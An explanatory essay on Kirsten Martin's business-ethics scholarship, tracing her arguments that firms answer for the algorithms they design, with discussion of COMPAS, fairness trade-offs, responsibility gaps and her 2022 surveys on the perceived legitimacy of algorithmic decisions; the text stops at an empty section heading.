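# Kirsten Martin on the ethics of algorithms and corporate responsibility for AI

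## Before 2018: technology as a question for business ethics

Kirsten Martin is a business ethicist who studies what companies owe to people when they build and sell technology. Her central claim is that a firm that designs an algorithm is morally responsible for what the algorithm does in use, especially when the design leaves people unable to find and correct its mistakes. Much of this argument already appears in her earlier work on employee monitoring, American internet companies in China, the trade in consumer data and online privacy.

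Martin took a bachelor's degree in industrial and operations engineering at the University of Michigan, then an MBA and a doctorate at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten Martin Appointed the H. John Heinz III Dean*. At George Washington University she held a chair in business ethics and ran the department of strategic management and public policy. She moved to Notre Dame in 2020, as Fox (2021) reported in *Kirsten Martin named director of Notre Dame's Technology Ethics Center*, and directed that centre from 2021 to 2023. Since 1 July 2025 she has been dean of Heinz College, Carnegie Mellon's school of information systems and public policy. Many websites still list her at Notre Dame, including the Mendoza College of Business faculty profile, *Kirsten Martin*. Her current biography is Carnegie Mellon University's *Kirsten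 Martin*.

### Algorithms and their mistakes

An algorithm is a sequence of steps that turns inputs into outputs. A simple one might reject every job applicant who lacks a degree. In machine learning, programmers supply a large set of past cases, the training data, instead of writing the rule themselves, and the program adjusts its internal settings until its outputs fit those cases. For hiring, the training data might be old application files and a record of who got the job. Flaws in the old decisions carry over to the program. If managers passed over qualified women for twenty years, a program that fits their record closely will tend to pass over qualified women too.

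The developer is the firm that designs the algorithm, the user is the employer who relies on it, and the subject is the applicant the decision is about.

Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them would do it well. The algorithm recommends 25 people, of whom 15 would do it well. The other 10 are false positives, people the algorithm wrongly classified as good hires. The 5 good applicants it turned down are false negatives. If the employer hires everyone recommended, it will find out about the false positives because they will do the job badly. It will probably never find out about the false negatives, since nobody follows rejected applicants' careers. An employer that judges the algorithm by its own personnel records will therefore miss the false negatives.

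In hiring, which error is worse depends on the stage. An employer drawing up an interview list can tolerate false positives, and a longer list may be more diverse. When making the final offer, the same employer usually fears a bad hire more than missing a good one. Someone has to decide how to balance the two errors, and accuracy alone does not determine the right balance. Martin calls an algorithm value-laden because it embodies such choices about what is good, fair or important.

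### Stakeholders, and the firm as a responsible party

The theory behind her work on companies comes from R. Edward Freeman, the University of Virginia scholar who co-wrote her first papers. Freeman defines a stakeholder as anyone who affects a firm or is affected by it. According to stakeholder theory, managers should run a company to create value for all of these people, including investors. In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman had argued instead that managers work for the owners and should make them as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom.

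The difference matters for algorithms. The developer of a hiring algorithm sells it to the employer, so if firms have duties only to owners and customers, the developer owes nothing to a rejected applicant, who has the most at stake. Under stakeholder theory, the developer has duties to the applicant too, but the theory is less helpful on how much weight the applicant should get. Freeman, Martin and Bobby Parmar later gave a book the subtitle "Responsible Business Without Trade-Offs". That is optimistic, because a looser cut-off in hiring helps good applicants who would have narrowly missed the stricter one but also leads the employer to make some bad hires.

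Friedman also objected that only people have responsibilities, so calling a business responsible is imprecise. In a well-known 1979 reply, the philosopher Peter French argued that a corporation's settled procedures for making decisions turn the acts of many employees into an act of the company, done for the company's reasons. The law already works this way when it holds a corporation liable. The argument has practical importance for software, where one programmer may clean the data, another set the cut-off, and a sales manager promise employers that nobody need check the results. The product may be indefensible even if each of them did a defensible job, and blaming the firm need not excuse any of them.

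Some evidence supports focusing on the firm. In *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology* (2022, first published in 2019), Martin, Shilton and Smith cite research by Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues, who set out to study individual engineers and found that corporate culture had a large effect on how they designed for privacy and security.

### From monitoring to China

Martin's first paper on technology, *Some Problems with Employee Monitoring* (2003), written with Freeman, examined the debate among companies, civil libertarians, lawyers and professional ethicists over employers who monitor their staff. Martin and Freeman reduced the debate to seven arguments and observed that people on every side had used them.

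A year later, Martin and Freeman (2004) challenged the underlying assumptions in *The Separation of Technology and Ethics in Business Ethics*. Freeman had long criticised what he called the separation thesis, the idea that business decisions and ethical decisions are different subjects. He and Martin proposed that their colleagues similarly separated technology from ethics. For example, an ethicist who takes monitoring software as given will ask whether an employer may install it, but will overlook the decisions someone made in designing it, such as counting keystrokes instead of finished work or preventing employees from seeing their own records.

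Martin and Freeman drew their alternative from science and technology studies, a field concerned with how technology and society shape each other. Madeleine Akrich, a scholar in that field, described designers as "inscribing" a prediction about the world into the objects they make. Martin has relied on this idea ever since. On this view, an engineer who decides what users can see and change has already made part of the moral decision, perhaps without noticing.

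In *The Impossibility of the Separation Thesis*, a reply to the philosopher Joakim Sandberg, Harris and Freeman (2008) argued that nobody can distinguish business concerns from ethical values at all. That seems too strong, because people who disagree about fairness can still agree on factual questions, such as how many good applicants an algorithm rejects. Martin's argument about design needs only the weaker premise that technical choices often have moral consequences, whether or not anyone examines them.

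In 2006, members of the US Congress questioned American technology companies about their business in China, where the government censors the internet. Google had just opened a Chinese search service that left out results the government banned. In *Internet Technologies in China*, Martin (2008) used the controversy to argue that business ethicists had underrated both the moral importance of technology and managers' influence over it.

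She opened with the companies' own defences. Mark Chandler of Cisco said that his firm "sells the same equipment to China that we sell worldwide." This implies that the buyer is responsible for anything that goes wrong in China, but people at Cisco decided what the equipment could do and who could buy it, and selling one product to everybody is also a decision. Jack Krumholtz of Microsoft said that his company lacked leverage over Chinese regulation. This is a stronger defence, since it makes little sense to blame a company for not doing what it cannot do, but Microsoft could still choose what it built and whether it stayed. Elliot Schrage of Google at least treated the launch as Google's decision and defended it as better for Chinese users and for the company.

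### Data as an industry, privacy as a contract

The China paper concerned firms with an identifiable product and buyer. Consumer data is a harder case because many companies handle it. In *Ethical Issues in the Big Data Industry*, Martin (2015) treated big data as an industry instead of a technology and traced its ethical problems to the resale of consumers' data in a secondary market.

Joseph Jerome set out Martin's argument at length in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Framing the "Big Data Industry"* (Martin has sat on that organisation's advisory board). Martin describes a supply chain in which shops and apps collect data, trackers and brokers combine it, and other companies buy the result to make predictions about people. Food companies have come to be held responsible for farming methods and labour conditions further up their supply chain, and Martin argues that a company that chooses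 its data suppliers likewise becomes responsible for how they treat people.

Martin makes two points about the industry as a whole. The first is that every firm that gathers or combines personal data adds a little to general surveillance, much as each factory adds to air pollution, and no firm pays for its share. The second is what she calls destructive demand, which arises when a consumer service becomes a front for selling its users' data, when standards are lower in the resale market than in the original one, and when consumers cannot hold the seller to account for the resale. She compares this to the mortgage crisis, in which the market for mortgage-backed securities distorted mortgage lending.

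Her remedies include review boards, professional checks on data quality, and procedures that would raise the cost of holding detailed records on individuals, so that firms bear some of the cost of surveillance. These remedies are the weaker half of the paper because Martin relied heavily on influential organisations, such as the Census Bureau, Microsoft and IBM, to lead. Her own pollution analogy counts against this approach, because a company that voluntarily pays a cost its competitors avoid puts itself at a disadvantage, which is the standard case for regulation. Jerome was sympathetic but did not think the proposals would solve the whole problem.

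The supply chain also raises a question about consent, because an applicant's score may depend on facts that the applicant gave to another company for another purpose. Martin (2015), in *Understanding Privacy Online*, which reached print in 2016, rejects two common accounts of privacy. On the first, privacy means keeping information inaccessible, so the applicant gave up any claim to it by sharing the facts. On the second, privacy means control, and a firm respects it by giving notice and letting people choose. Among Martin's examples is Verizon, which mined customers' calls and browsing to show other businesses where people were and what they bought. The company could argue that this complied with its written privacy notice, but customers were still surprised.

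Her alternative borrows from the business ethicists Thomas Donaldson and Thomas Dunfee, who explain local moral rules as agreements that members of a community would reasonably make. Martin begins with imaginary recluses who share nothing and so have perfect privacy. Nobody wants to live like that, which is why solitary confinement is a punishment. People have to share information to form friendships, trade and work together, and they do so selectively, telling a doctor things they would not tell an employer. This sharing gives rise to unwritten rules about what information passes, who receives it and how they may use it.

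A firm violates privacy when it changes any of these terms against the community's understanding. When Facebook bought the fitness app Moves, it changed who held the data. When it altered the newsfeeds of 700,000 people to see whether their own posts became more cheerful or gloomier, it changed how it used posts it already held legitimately. Martin had some evidence that such local rules exist. In *Diminished or Just Different* (Martin, 2012), she used vignettes, short invented scenarios whose details the researcher varies, and found that members of a community understood its privacy rules better than outsiders did.

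If companies track everyone for long enough, people will come to expect it, and a theory that ties privacy to expectations may then give no grounds for objecting. Martin's partial answer is that local rules bind people only if they have consented and can speak up or leave, and that no community may adopt a rule that violates certain universal principles. A rule that allowed reading the personal email of everyone of a particular race would be void no matter how many people had got used to it. This answer is weakest where one company dominates and leaving is hard, as on a good part of the internet.

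Martin's change to the firm's role carried over to her work on algorithms. Under the notice-and-choice model, a company meets its duty by publishing a policy, and the rest is up to the individual. Martin made the company a party to the agreement, with a continuing duty to keep it beneficial to both sides.

### Two ways to excuse the developer

She next applied this view of the firm to algorithms in *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms* (Martin, 2017), which the *Journal of Business Ethics* published in 2018. Two positions conflicted with this approach. They contradict each other about what an algorithm is, but both imply that the developer is not responsible.

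On the first view, an algorithm is a neutral tool and its user is responsible for what happens. Chandler's remark about Cisco's equipment comes close to this view, and according to Martin and Freeman, many business ethicists had assumed something similar without defending it. The view is partly sensible, since nobody blames the maker of a spreadsheet for fraudulent accounts, and an employer knows things about the vacancy that a developer does not.

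It fits a hiring algorithm much less well. Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician and critic of big data whose work Martin cites, wrote in *Why We Need Accountable Algorithms* (Cato Unbound, 2017) that "There is no such thing as a morally neutral algorithm." She argued that designers build ethics into the objective function, the quantity that a program maximizes or minimizes. A developer who designs a program to find people who will stay for five years selects a different workforce than one who designs it to find people who will sell the most. The five-year goal may also put applicants likely to take time out for children at a disadvantage. An employer who buys the program may never learn that the developer chose between such goals.

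The second position accepts that algorithms do a great deal, but concludes that their makers no longer control them. The philosopher Andreas Matthias set it out carefully in 2004. He argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control and foresee, and that the maker of a machine that keeps learning in use can do neither. This leaves a "responsibility gap" in which nobody answers for what the machine does. Martin knew the problem through Deborah Johnson, who discussed it in the *Journal of Business Ethics* in 2015. Johnson did not accept that the gap was inevitable, and thought it depended on what people chose to build and how they assigned responsibility. Jenna Burrell, whom Martin also cites, argued in 2016 that machine-learning models complex enough to be useful are to some degree unavoidably hard to understand. That supports the premise about complexity, but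 Burrell did not conclude that developers are blameless.

Martin complains that when people ask how an algorithm reached its decision, companies usually reply "it's complicated". She notes that Enron and the sellers of mortgage-backed securities had relied on the same reply.

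## 2018 and 2019: why the firm that builds an algorithm answers for it

In *Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, Martin answers both excuses by looking at what a developer decides during design. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Algorithms are value-laden.
2. An algorithm takes over some of the tasks in a decision, and its design settles which tasks remain for people.
3. The developer makes both sets of choices, and other people find them hard to undo once the algorithm is in use.
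4. The developer is therefore responsible for both. If its design prevents people from taking responsibility within a decision, the developer must answer for the algorithm's moral consequences in use.

Martin's argument is unusual in concluding that a developer becomes more responsible as it leaves other people less to do. Most people would accept that a firm answers for a faulty product.

### COMPAS and the values in an algorithm

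Martin's main example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. COMPAS calculates its risk scores from a questionnaire about the defendant's criminal history and attitudes to crime, according to MIT Technology Review. Martin holds that algorithms like COMPAS are value-laden in three ways.

Algorithms have moral consequences. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica compared the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. Only a fifth of the people it had marked as likely to commit a violent crime went on to do so. A judge who accepted such scores without question could keep people in prison longer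 for crimes they were never going to commit.

Algorithms also reinforce or undercut the principles that ought to govern a decision. The COMPAS questionnaire covers matters a defendant cannot control, such as whether a parent went to prison. These facts may well help to predict crime, but that does not settle whether they should affect a sentence. The principle that people should not be sentenced for what they cannot control needs some care, since judges often show leniency to the young, and nobody controls their age. Still, a man who gets a longer sentence because of his father's record would have a grievance even if the predictions were more accurate.

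Finally, algorithms can enable or diminish people's rights and dignity. Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, kept the tool's formula secret, so defendants could not challenge how it weighed their answers. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected to his sentence partly for this reason. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016. It let judges keep using COMPAS as long as they received written warnings about its limits and did not treat the score as decisive.

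The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that values enter algorithms partly through design choices inside the program, because evidence alone does not settle which conclusion a program should draw. Her argument counts against the view that the values here lie only in the questionnaire and in what the court does with the score, and that the calculation in between is just statistics.

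### How design assigns tasks

Even if algorithms are value-laden, the developer might be only one of several responsible parties. To single out the developer, Martin also needs a claim about how technology divides up work.

She takes it partly from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who wrote about a door with a hydraulic closer. The closer replaces a porter, whose job would have been to shut the door without hitting anyone. It also makes visitors push harder, and Latour observed that small children and frail adults might not get in at all. He compared the morality people hand over to such devices with the missing mass physicists look for in the universe.

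Martin combines this with Akrich's idea that designers inscribe their predictions about the world in what they make. On this view, a developer who keeps a sentencing formula secret has predicted that nobody in court will challenge the score, and has helped make that prediction come true. The secrecy prevents the defendant's lawyer from checking the score, although someone still should.

A firm that develops an algorithm and prevents everyone else from checking it takes on the job of checking it. Similarly, a landlord who locks the fuse box and keeps the only key has to deal with blown fuses, even if the lease tells tenants to look after the flat. Martin regards the firm as taking on this responsibility voluntarily, because it could have designed the product differently.

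### Living with mistakes

In *Designing Ethical Algorithms*, Martin (2019) asks what a responsible design would contain. She starts from the premise that every way of making decisions produces mistakes, whether people or programs decide.

Martin calls false positives and false negatives category mistakes, because they put people in the wrong category. A process mistake is a fault in how the algorithm reaches its answer. A hiring program that considers marital status makes a process mistake even if it picks the best candidate. Programs that learn from past cases can make such mistakes without anyone intending it, and counting good and bad hires alone won't reveal them.

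A good design allows people to identify, judge and correct mistakes. Martin contrasts a factory that inspects its finished goods with a machine that labels and ships each item without inspection. Which mistakes are worse depends on the setting. Doctors who screen for cancer would rather raise a false alarm than miss a tumour, while criminal courts are supposed to worry more about convicting the innocent than about acquitting the guilty. Correction matters most when an algorithm's output becomes part of the data for its next version, because uncorrected mistakes then cause more of the same.

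This gives Martin an answer to developers who say they meant no harm: "while mistakes may be inadvertent, governance decisions are not." A developer may not know that its program turns down good applicants from a particular town, but it does know whether it gave anyone a way to find out.

Martin proposes two features that would help. The first, which she calls social embeddedness, puts an answer in context. A judge could compare a defendant's score with the scores of others who committed the same crime, or change some of the inputs and see how the score changes. The second, reflection, is the ability to go back over past answers and question them. In an example Martin borrows from O'Neil, Amazon works hard to find customers its programs have misjudged, because it wants to keep them. Employers seldom check whether they have misjudged rejected applicants, although they could, for instance by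 interviewing a few of them at random.

Users need both features because dealing with a mistake requires spotting it and being able to correct it. Martin thinks most of the responsibility shifts to users if they have both features, but that if they have neither, the developer bears a high degree of responsibility and users bear none. Excusing users entirely seems wrong, because a court that buys a secret formula for sentencing has also made a choice, and blaming the developer more is no reason to blame the court less.

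Some evidence suggests that social embeddedness is harder to achieve than it sounds. In 2022 Yaniv Yacoby, Ben Green and colleagues showed eight sitting state judges how a pretrial risk assessment would change if facts about the defendant were slightly different, which is close to what Martin suggests. The judges at first mistook the hypothetical facts for real ones. Once they understood the mistake, they ignored the hypotheticals, saying that their job was to decide about the actual defendant. The sample was small, but the judges had a principled reason, so a clearer screen would probably not have changed their minds.

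### How large a role an algorithm should have

Martin argues that people need more control over decisions that matter more. Her threshold model is a graph that plots the size of the algorithm's role against the decision's importance in society. When that role is large, people have little ability to govern the decision. The threshold marks the point where the role becomes too large, and it falls as the decision becomes more important.

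Few people would mind if a program chose the colour of road paint by itself, but sentencing is a pivotal decision, meaning one with large effects on a person's life or on society. Martin concludes that COMPAS had too large a role in it. A company can also cross the threshold because its decisions have become more important. In 2016 Facebook responded to complaints of liberal bias in its trending news by removing the staff who checked the stories and leaving the choice to an algorithm. Martin thought this was backwards, because so many people had come to rely on Facebook for news.

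Martin's most instructive case is that of Catherine Taylor, who applied for a job at the Red Cross and was turned down. An algorithm had compiled a dossier on her that included damaging facts about somebody else. The program had labelled Taylor as someone with a bad record, which Martin calls a category mistake, and nobody at the Red Cross caught it in time to help her.

Taylor's application for federal housing was later rejected because of the same false information. This time an official questioned whether the records were hers instead of accepting the algorithm's result as final. Martin says the official took on a larger role and so reduced the algorithm's, which is appropriate when a government is allocating housing.

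The example supports her, but it also complicates the argument about developers. The official could question the match because she could see it. A bare score of 3 out of 10 would have given her much less to go on, so design mattered. But the official caught the mistake in her case and the Red Cross missed it in the other, which suggests that the Red Cross was partly to blame for the lost job. Correcting one housing decision also doesn't correct the dossier, and only whoever compiles it can prevent it from misleading the next employer who buys it.

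Martin's threshold model is rough because she gives no way to measure either axis, so two people who disagree about an algorithm can draw the line in different places. Reducing a program's role in the most serious cases may also lead to more deaths if the program makes fewer mistakes than a doctor. Deborah Johnson notes in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022) that algorithms can detect very small tumours that people could not.

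Martin could reply that people can govern a program without second-guessing each answer, by auditing its results and changing it when it goes wrong. Her questions for executives include whether the algorithm decides better than people do. That reply seems right to me, but it weakens the model, because a person might then have almost no role in an individual decision that is plainly pivotal.

### Three grounds for responsibility

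Martin gives three reasons why the developer, rather than the buyer or a regulator, should make sure that people can govern an algorithm.

The first reason is the developer's unique position. Just as doctors have a duty to help because they know how, developers have a duty because they have knowledge and access that nobody else has. If they do not plan for mistakes, other people will struggle to do so later. This argument is persuasive for a secret program, but less so when a large buyer could insist on changes before signing the contract.

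Her second reason is that a developer joins the community in which its product makes decisions. Northpointe chose to sell to courts, where due process is the norm, and a company that will not explain its program should not sell it there. In *Excerpt from Ethical Implications and Accountability of Algorithms*, a version abridged for her textbook, Martin compares the developer to a maker of factory equipment, who has to understand both safety law and the norms of the industry. This is the social contract argument from her work on privacy, and it is the strongest of the three grounds because it applies directly to firms.

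The third reason concerns professional identity. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgments in doing science. No evidence proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist has to decide how much is enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. Scientists should demand more evidence that a drug is not poisonous than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. A programmer who sets a cut-off for risk scores faces the same kind of decision. Martin concludes that planning for mistakes is part of being a good computer scientist. Her argument gives individual programmers a reason to care about mistakes, but it does less to show what their employer owes.

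In 2019, Martin and colleagues added a more practical reason: firms had to restrain themselves because outside oversight of new digital technology was still undeveloped. They acknowledged that this might change. The three grounds would still apply under better regulation, since a firm can have moral duties that the law also enforces.

### Unfairness that no developer can remove

One objection is that a developer cannot be at fault for unfairness it cannot avoid. Northpointe disputed ProPublica's findings, arguing that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates. Both sides could be right, as some invented numbers show.

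Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 defendants. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 250 will. A program treats the groups alike in two respects: in each group, it flags 60% of the people who will reoffend, and 60% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 250 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 750 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
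| Total flagged | 500 | 250 |
| Flagged but will not reoffend | 200 | 100 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 13% |

The false-positive rate is the share of people who will not reoffend but get flagged anyway. It is three times as high in group A, although a flag means the same thing in both groups. In general, if a fraction p of a group reoffends, the program flags a fraction t of those reoffenders, and a fraction v of everyone flagged reoffends, then

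false-positive rate = t × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v.

When p differs between groups, a developer can equalise the false-positive rates only by letting t or v differ, unless the program produces no false positives or catches no reoffenders. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result for risk scores in 2016.

One could reply on Martin's behalf that in the 2019 paper she asks for mistakes that people can govern, not for an algorithm that makes none. She tells development teams to find out whether mistakes fall disproportionately on one group, and whether that is fair. The arithmetic makes these questions more pressing because someone has to choose which kind of equality to give up. A developer that makes this choice without disclosing it takes the choice away from the courts and the public.

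This reconstructed reply works for blame, because the developer answers for hiding the choice and not for the mathematics. It is less help to a defendant in group A. Once everyone understands the disparity, a court can accept it, replace it with a different disparity or stop using the program, and Martin does not say in her account of governance which the court should do.

### Opaque models and many hands

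Another objection is that nobody chose to make some algorithms inscrutable. In *Inscrutable processes*, Ferreira distinguishes between programs whose owners hide how they work and programs that are too complicated for any person to follow, such as deep-learning systems with up to billions of factors. COMPAS was secret, so it is an easy case for Martin. A deep-learning system is a harder case because even its developer may not be able to explain a particular answer.

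Martin replies in a footnote that justifiable inscrutability is rare, and that designing an inscrutable algorithm makes the developer responsible for its mistakes in any case. She gives little evidence for the first claim, and the spread of deep learning has made it harder to defend. Her second claim is stronger. Ferreira, who thinks people can sometimes reasonably follow guidance they do not understand, agrees that developers still choose the training data, the goal and the role the algorithm will play, and that people can hold them to account for those choices.

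Another defense of Martin separates her two types of mistake. Finding category mistakes requires good records of what happened afterwards, but no understanding of how the program works. Process mistakes are harder to find, because a program can infer marital status from other facts without anyone noticing. Testers can change one input at a time and see what happens, but they are unlikely to find every way the program can make that inference.

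Developers also cannot foresee everything that users will do. In *From decision aiding to the massive use of algorithms*, Bellenguez, Brauner and Tsoukiàs (2024) treat this as a limit on designers' responsibility, but hold that designers still bear part of it. Blame for past harm is only one kind of responsibility, however. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) argues that designers can take responsibility for future consequences even when they do not meet the usual conditions for blame. A firm that cannot predict its product's mistakes can still promise to look for them and correct them.

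Another problem is "many hands", the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. The political theorist Dennis Thompson introduced the phrase in 1980 to write about public officials, and in 1996 Helen Nissenbaum made it one of her four barriers to accountability in computing. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer, Nissenbaum and colleagues argue that machine learning has made such barriers higher. For *Attributions of ethical responsibility by Artificial Intelligence practitioners* (2020), Orr and Davis interviewed 21 practitioners in Australia, a third each from universities, government and private firms. The practitioners accepted some responsibility but assigned the rest to the powerful bodies that set the terms of their work, to users, and to systems that develop beyond their control. The interviews are good evidence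 of how practitioners think, but people have an obvious motive to place responsibility elsewhere.

Martin holds the firm responsible. She and her colleagues say that when a design team produces a decision process that users cannot judge or correct, responsibility can fall on the company that employs the team. This addresses cases where many people in one company contribute to a design. It helps less when one firm supplies the data, a second trains the model and a third sells the finished product, because each controls only part of the design. Martin's earlier argument about data supply chains suggests that each firm should answer for the suppliers it chooses, but dividing the blame among the firms would take further work.

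Johnson describes accountability as a social practice in which an actor owes an explanation to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, that can question and sanction the actor. Martin makes a strong case that developers are the right actors, but a rejected applicant who agrees with her still needs a forum to hear the complaint.

### Control in name only

The most serious objection to Martin's argument is that it gives firms an easy way to escape blame. If developers become responsible by shutting people out of decisions, a developer can add an override button, tell users the final decision is theirs, and blame them when something goes wrong.

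The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. Martin cites Elish in 2019 for a different purpose, using aircraft autopilots as an example of designers deliberately giving people a role because some decisions are too important to leave to a computer. She does not discuss the danger to her own argument. She was evidently interested in the problem, since her 2022 textbook reprints Karen Hao's article "When Algorithms Mess Up, the Nearest Human Gets the Blame".

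Her framework contains a partial answer. Responsibility shifts to users only if they can identify, judge and correct mistakes, and an override button alone only lets them make corrections. By this standard, the Wisconsin court was too easily satisfied in the Loomis case. It relied on the judge's freedom to depart from the score, but the judge, like Loomis, could not see how COMPAS had weighed the answers.

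The case is harder when a user has all the relevant information but no time to read it. Suppose a clerk must review 200 applications a day and write a report each time she disagrees with the program. Her employer set those terms, so it deserves much of the blame. But if the developer sold the program by promising that one clerk could do the work of ten, it helped create the problem, and Martin's reasoning about delegation should apply to that promise as much as to the code. A developer that wants to claim it has handed over control could test this by planting known mistakes among the applications and counting how many the clerks catch.

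## 2022: surveys of when people accept an algorithm's decision

Martin's case for holding developers responsible rests on moral argument and examples, which cannot show when people regard an algorithm's decision as legitimate. In 2022 she and Ari Waldman, then a law professor at Northeastern University, published two studies that measured perceived legitimacy, the degree to which people judge a decision proper and acceptable. The psychologist Tom Tyler had found that people often accept decisions that go against them if the process was fair. If the same is true of algorithms, a firm might win acceptance for its decisions by adding an appeal or an audit.

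### Building a scenario

*Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (Martin and Waldman, 2022) studied decisions by firms, using nine surveys with 4,227 American respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each respondent read 20 to 30 short scenarios and moved a slider to show how far they agreed with the statement "This decision is legitimate." The slider ran from −100 to +100, but respondents could not see the numbers.

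This is the factorial vignette method. The researchers write a scenario with several slots, and a computer fills each slot at random. In one scenario, a grocery store uses a program to decide whom to hire by predicting how well applicants would do the job (the decision). The store turns an applicant down (the outcome). The program turns out to have considered the applicant's race and ethnicity (an extra factor), and the applicant learns that a review board hears appeals (the governance). Other scenarios might have a music playlist as the decision, the day of the week as the extra factor or an annual audit as the governance. Five decisions, two outcomes, three extra factors and five kinds of governance make 150 possible scenarios.

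Because the parts vary independently, a regression can estimate how much each one raises or lowers the rating. In the survey that varied all four parts, the baseline scenario was a minor decision with a good outcome, which used the person's online activity and came with a notice that a computer had made it. This scenario scored 29. A pivotal decision lowered the score by 19 points, a bad outcome by 17 and the use of race by 40, while an appeal raised it by less than 2. These estimates put the grocery applicant's scenario at about −45.

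Few people could say how much race matters to them compared with the chance to appeal, and some would not answer honestly. Rating whole scenarios avoids both problems. But someone who reads 30 similar scenarios in ten minutes will notice which parts keep changing, and this may exaggerate the effects of those parts.

### Importance, outcomes and race

A separate group of 1,024 people judged how much each decision mattered. They considered hiring and insurance claims the most pivotal, and advertisements and playlists the least. When only the decision varied between scenarios, pivotal decisions scored 47 points lower than minor ones. In the survey that added outcomes, a bad outcome lowered the score by 44 points.

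In their closing discussion, Martin and Waldman write that good outcomes bring no gain for minor decisions. This makes sense only in comparison with scenarios that mentioned no outcome. Minor decisions averaged 51 in those scenarios, 50 when they turned out well and −9 when they turned out badly. Pivotal decisions scored about 4 with no outcome, 23 with a good one and −3 with a bad one. Respondents may have assumed that a program would get a minor decision like a playlist right, so a good outcome did not raise the score but a bad one lowered it sharply.

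Using race lowered ratings by 40 to 47 points compared with using online activity. Even using the day of the week, which is arbitrary but not discriminatory, lowered them by 23 to 35 points. The average rating for decisions with good outcomes fell from 33 to −34 when race was a factor, and an appeal raised it only to −25.

One of the nine surveys described decisions made by people, and it averaged −17. The matching survey about algorithms averaged −21. Martin and Waldman report both averages but don't compare them. Pivotal decisions lost 26 points when people made them and 23 when algorithms did. Their first result therefore gives little support to Martin's threshold model, under which algorithms should have a smaller role in important decisions, because people may judge important decisions more strictly whoever makes them.

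Treyger, Taylor and colleagues (2023) found a clearer difference in *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm*, where Americans judged algorithms more harshly than people for identical employment decisions. Respondents to Martin and Waldman's two matching surveys may have objected so strongly to the use of race that a smaller difference of this kind did not show.

### What an appeal adds

In the survey that varied only the decision and its governance, decisions that could be appealed scored 4.5 points higher than those with notice alone, a small gain on a 200-point scale. Compared with notice alone, decisions with an external audit scored 3 points lower, and those with human oversight or an impact assessment scored about 6.5 points lower. Martin and Waldman concluded that only an appeal makes people see algorithmic decisions as more legitimate.

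A bigger problem is that the regressions use notice as the baseline, so they cannot show whether any kind of governance is better than none. That requires comparing the average ratings from separate surveys.

| What the scenarios described | No governance mentioned | Some form of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 25.5 | 18.6 |
| Decision and outcome | 14.1 | 19.3 |
| Decision and extra factor | −14.1 | −11.4 |
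| Decision, outcome and extra factor | −20.7 | −9.8 |

Among scenarios that gave only the decision, those that mentioned governance scored lower. If the five kinds of governance came up equally often, scenarios with an appeal averaged about 25, the same as scenarios that mentioned no governance. The appeal may have looked good only because the alternatives put people off. Perhaps a notice or an audit makes people think there is something to worry about. Schilke and Reimann (2026) argue in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* that people who disclose their use of AI are trusted less because the disclosure raises doubts about legitimacy, though they were writing about generative AI.

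But when respondents had more to object to, as in the last row, notice alone scores about −10 by the same calculation, ten points better than no governance, and adding an appeal helps very little. An appeal helped most when the scenario included an outcome but no suspect factor. It raised the score for decisions with bad outcomes from −4 to 18, still well below the score for decisions with good outcomes.

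Comparisons between the surveys are less reliable than comparisons within one, because the surveys were spread over four months and had different respondents. Even so, the averages do not support a general claim that notices and impact assessments achieve nothing.

### Decisions by government

*Governing algorithmic decisions*, a companion study by Waldman and Martin, dealt with public policy. In it, 294 respondents rated decisions made by algorithms and 305 rated the same decisions made by people. The decisions were about which potholes to fix, which schools to fund, where to send police patrols, which health services patients receive and whom to release on parole. Each scenario also gave the source of the data and the share of decisions that were wrong, from 10% to 50%.

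Decisions made by algorithms received an average rating of 9 with human oversight, −4 with notice and −26 with neither. Decisions made by humans averaged −9. Overall, oversight raised ratings by 11 points more than notice did, but the difference was 2 points for decisions about potholes and 19 for decisions about parole.

This conflicts with the study of firms, where oversight did no better than notice and sometimes did worse. Both studies used nearly identical wording, saying that the organisation hired a professional to oversee the decision. The results may differ because respondents in the government study always knew how often the program was wrong, so the professional had mistakes to catch. People may also trust an official overseer more than a company's. Neither study tested these explanations.

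The score of −26 also needs careful interpretation, because the two studies presented "no governance" differently. In the study of firms, the scenario did not mention governance. In the government study, it stated that the organisation neither notified citizens nor provided oversight, which sounds like an admission of neglect. The scenarios about human decisions contained no such sentence, so the 18-point gap between people and unsupervised algorithms is not a fair comparison.

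Respondents were harder on people in other ways. Each additional ten percentage points of mistakes lowered ratings of human decision-makers by 15 points and of algorithms by 11. Using general data about someone's browsing, instead of data gathered for the purpose, lowered ratings of people by 23 points and of algorithms by 8. Waldman and Martin had also expected mistakes to lower ratings more in pivotal decisions, but the effect was about the same for parole decisions as for pothole repairs. Respondents apparently saw less difference than Martin does between a mistake in road repair and wrongly keeping someone in prison, at least when the scenario expressed both as percentages.

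### Newer experiments

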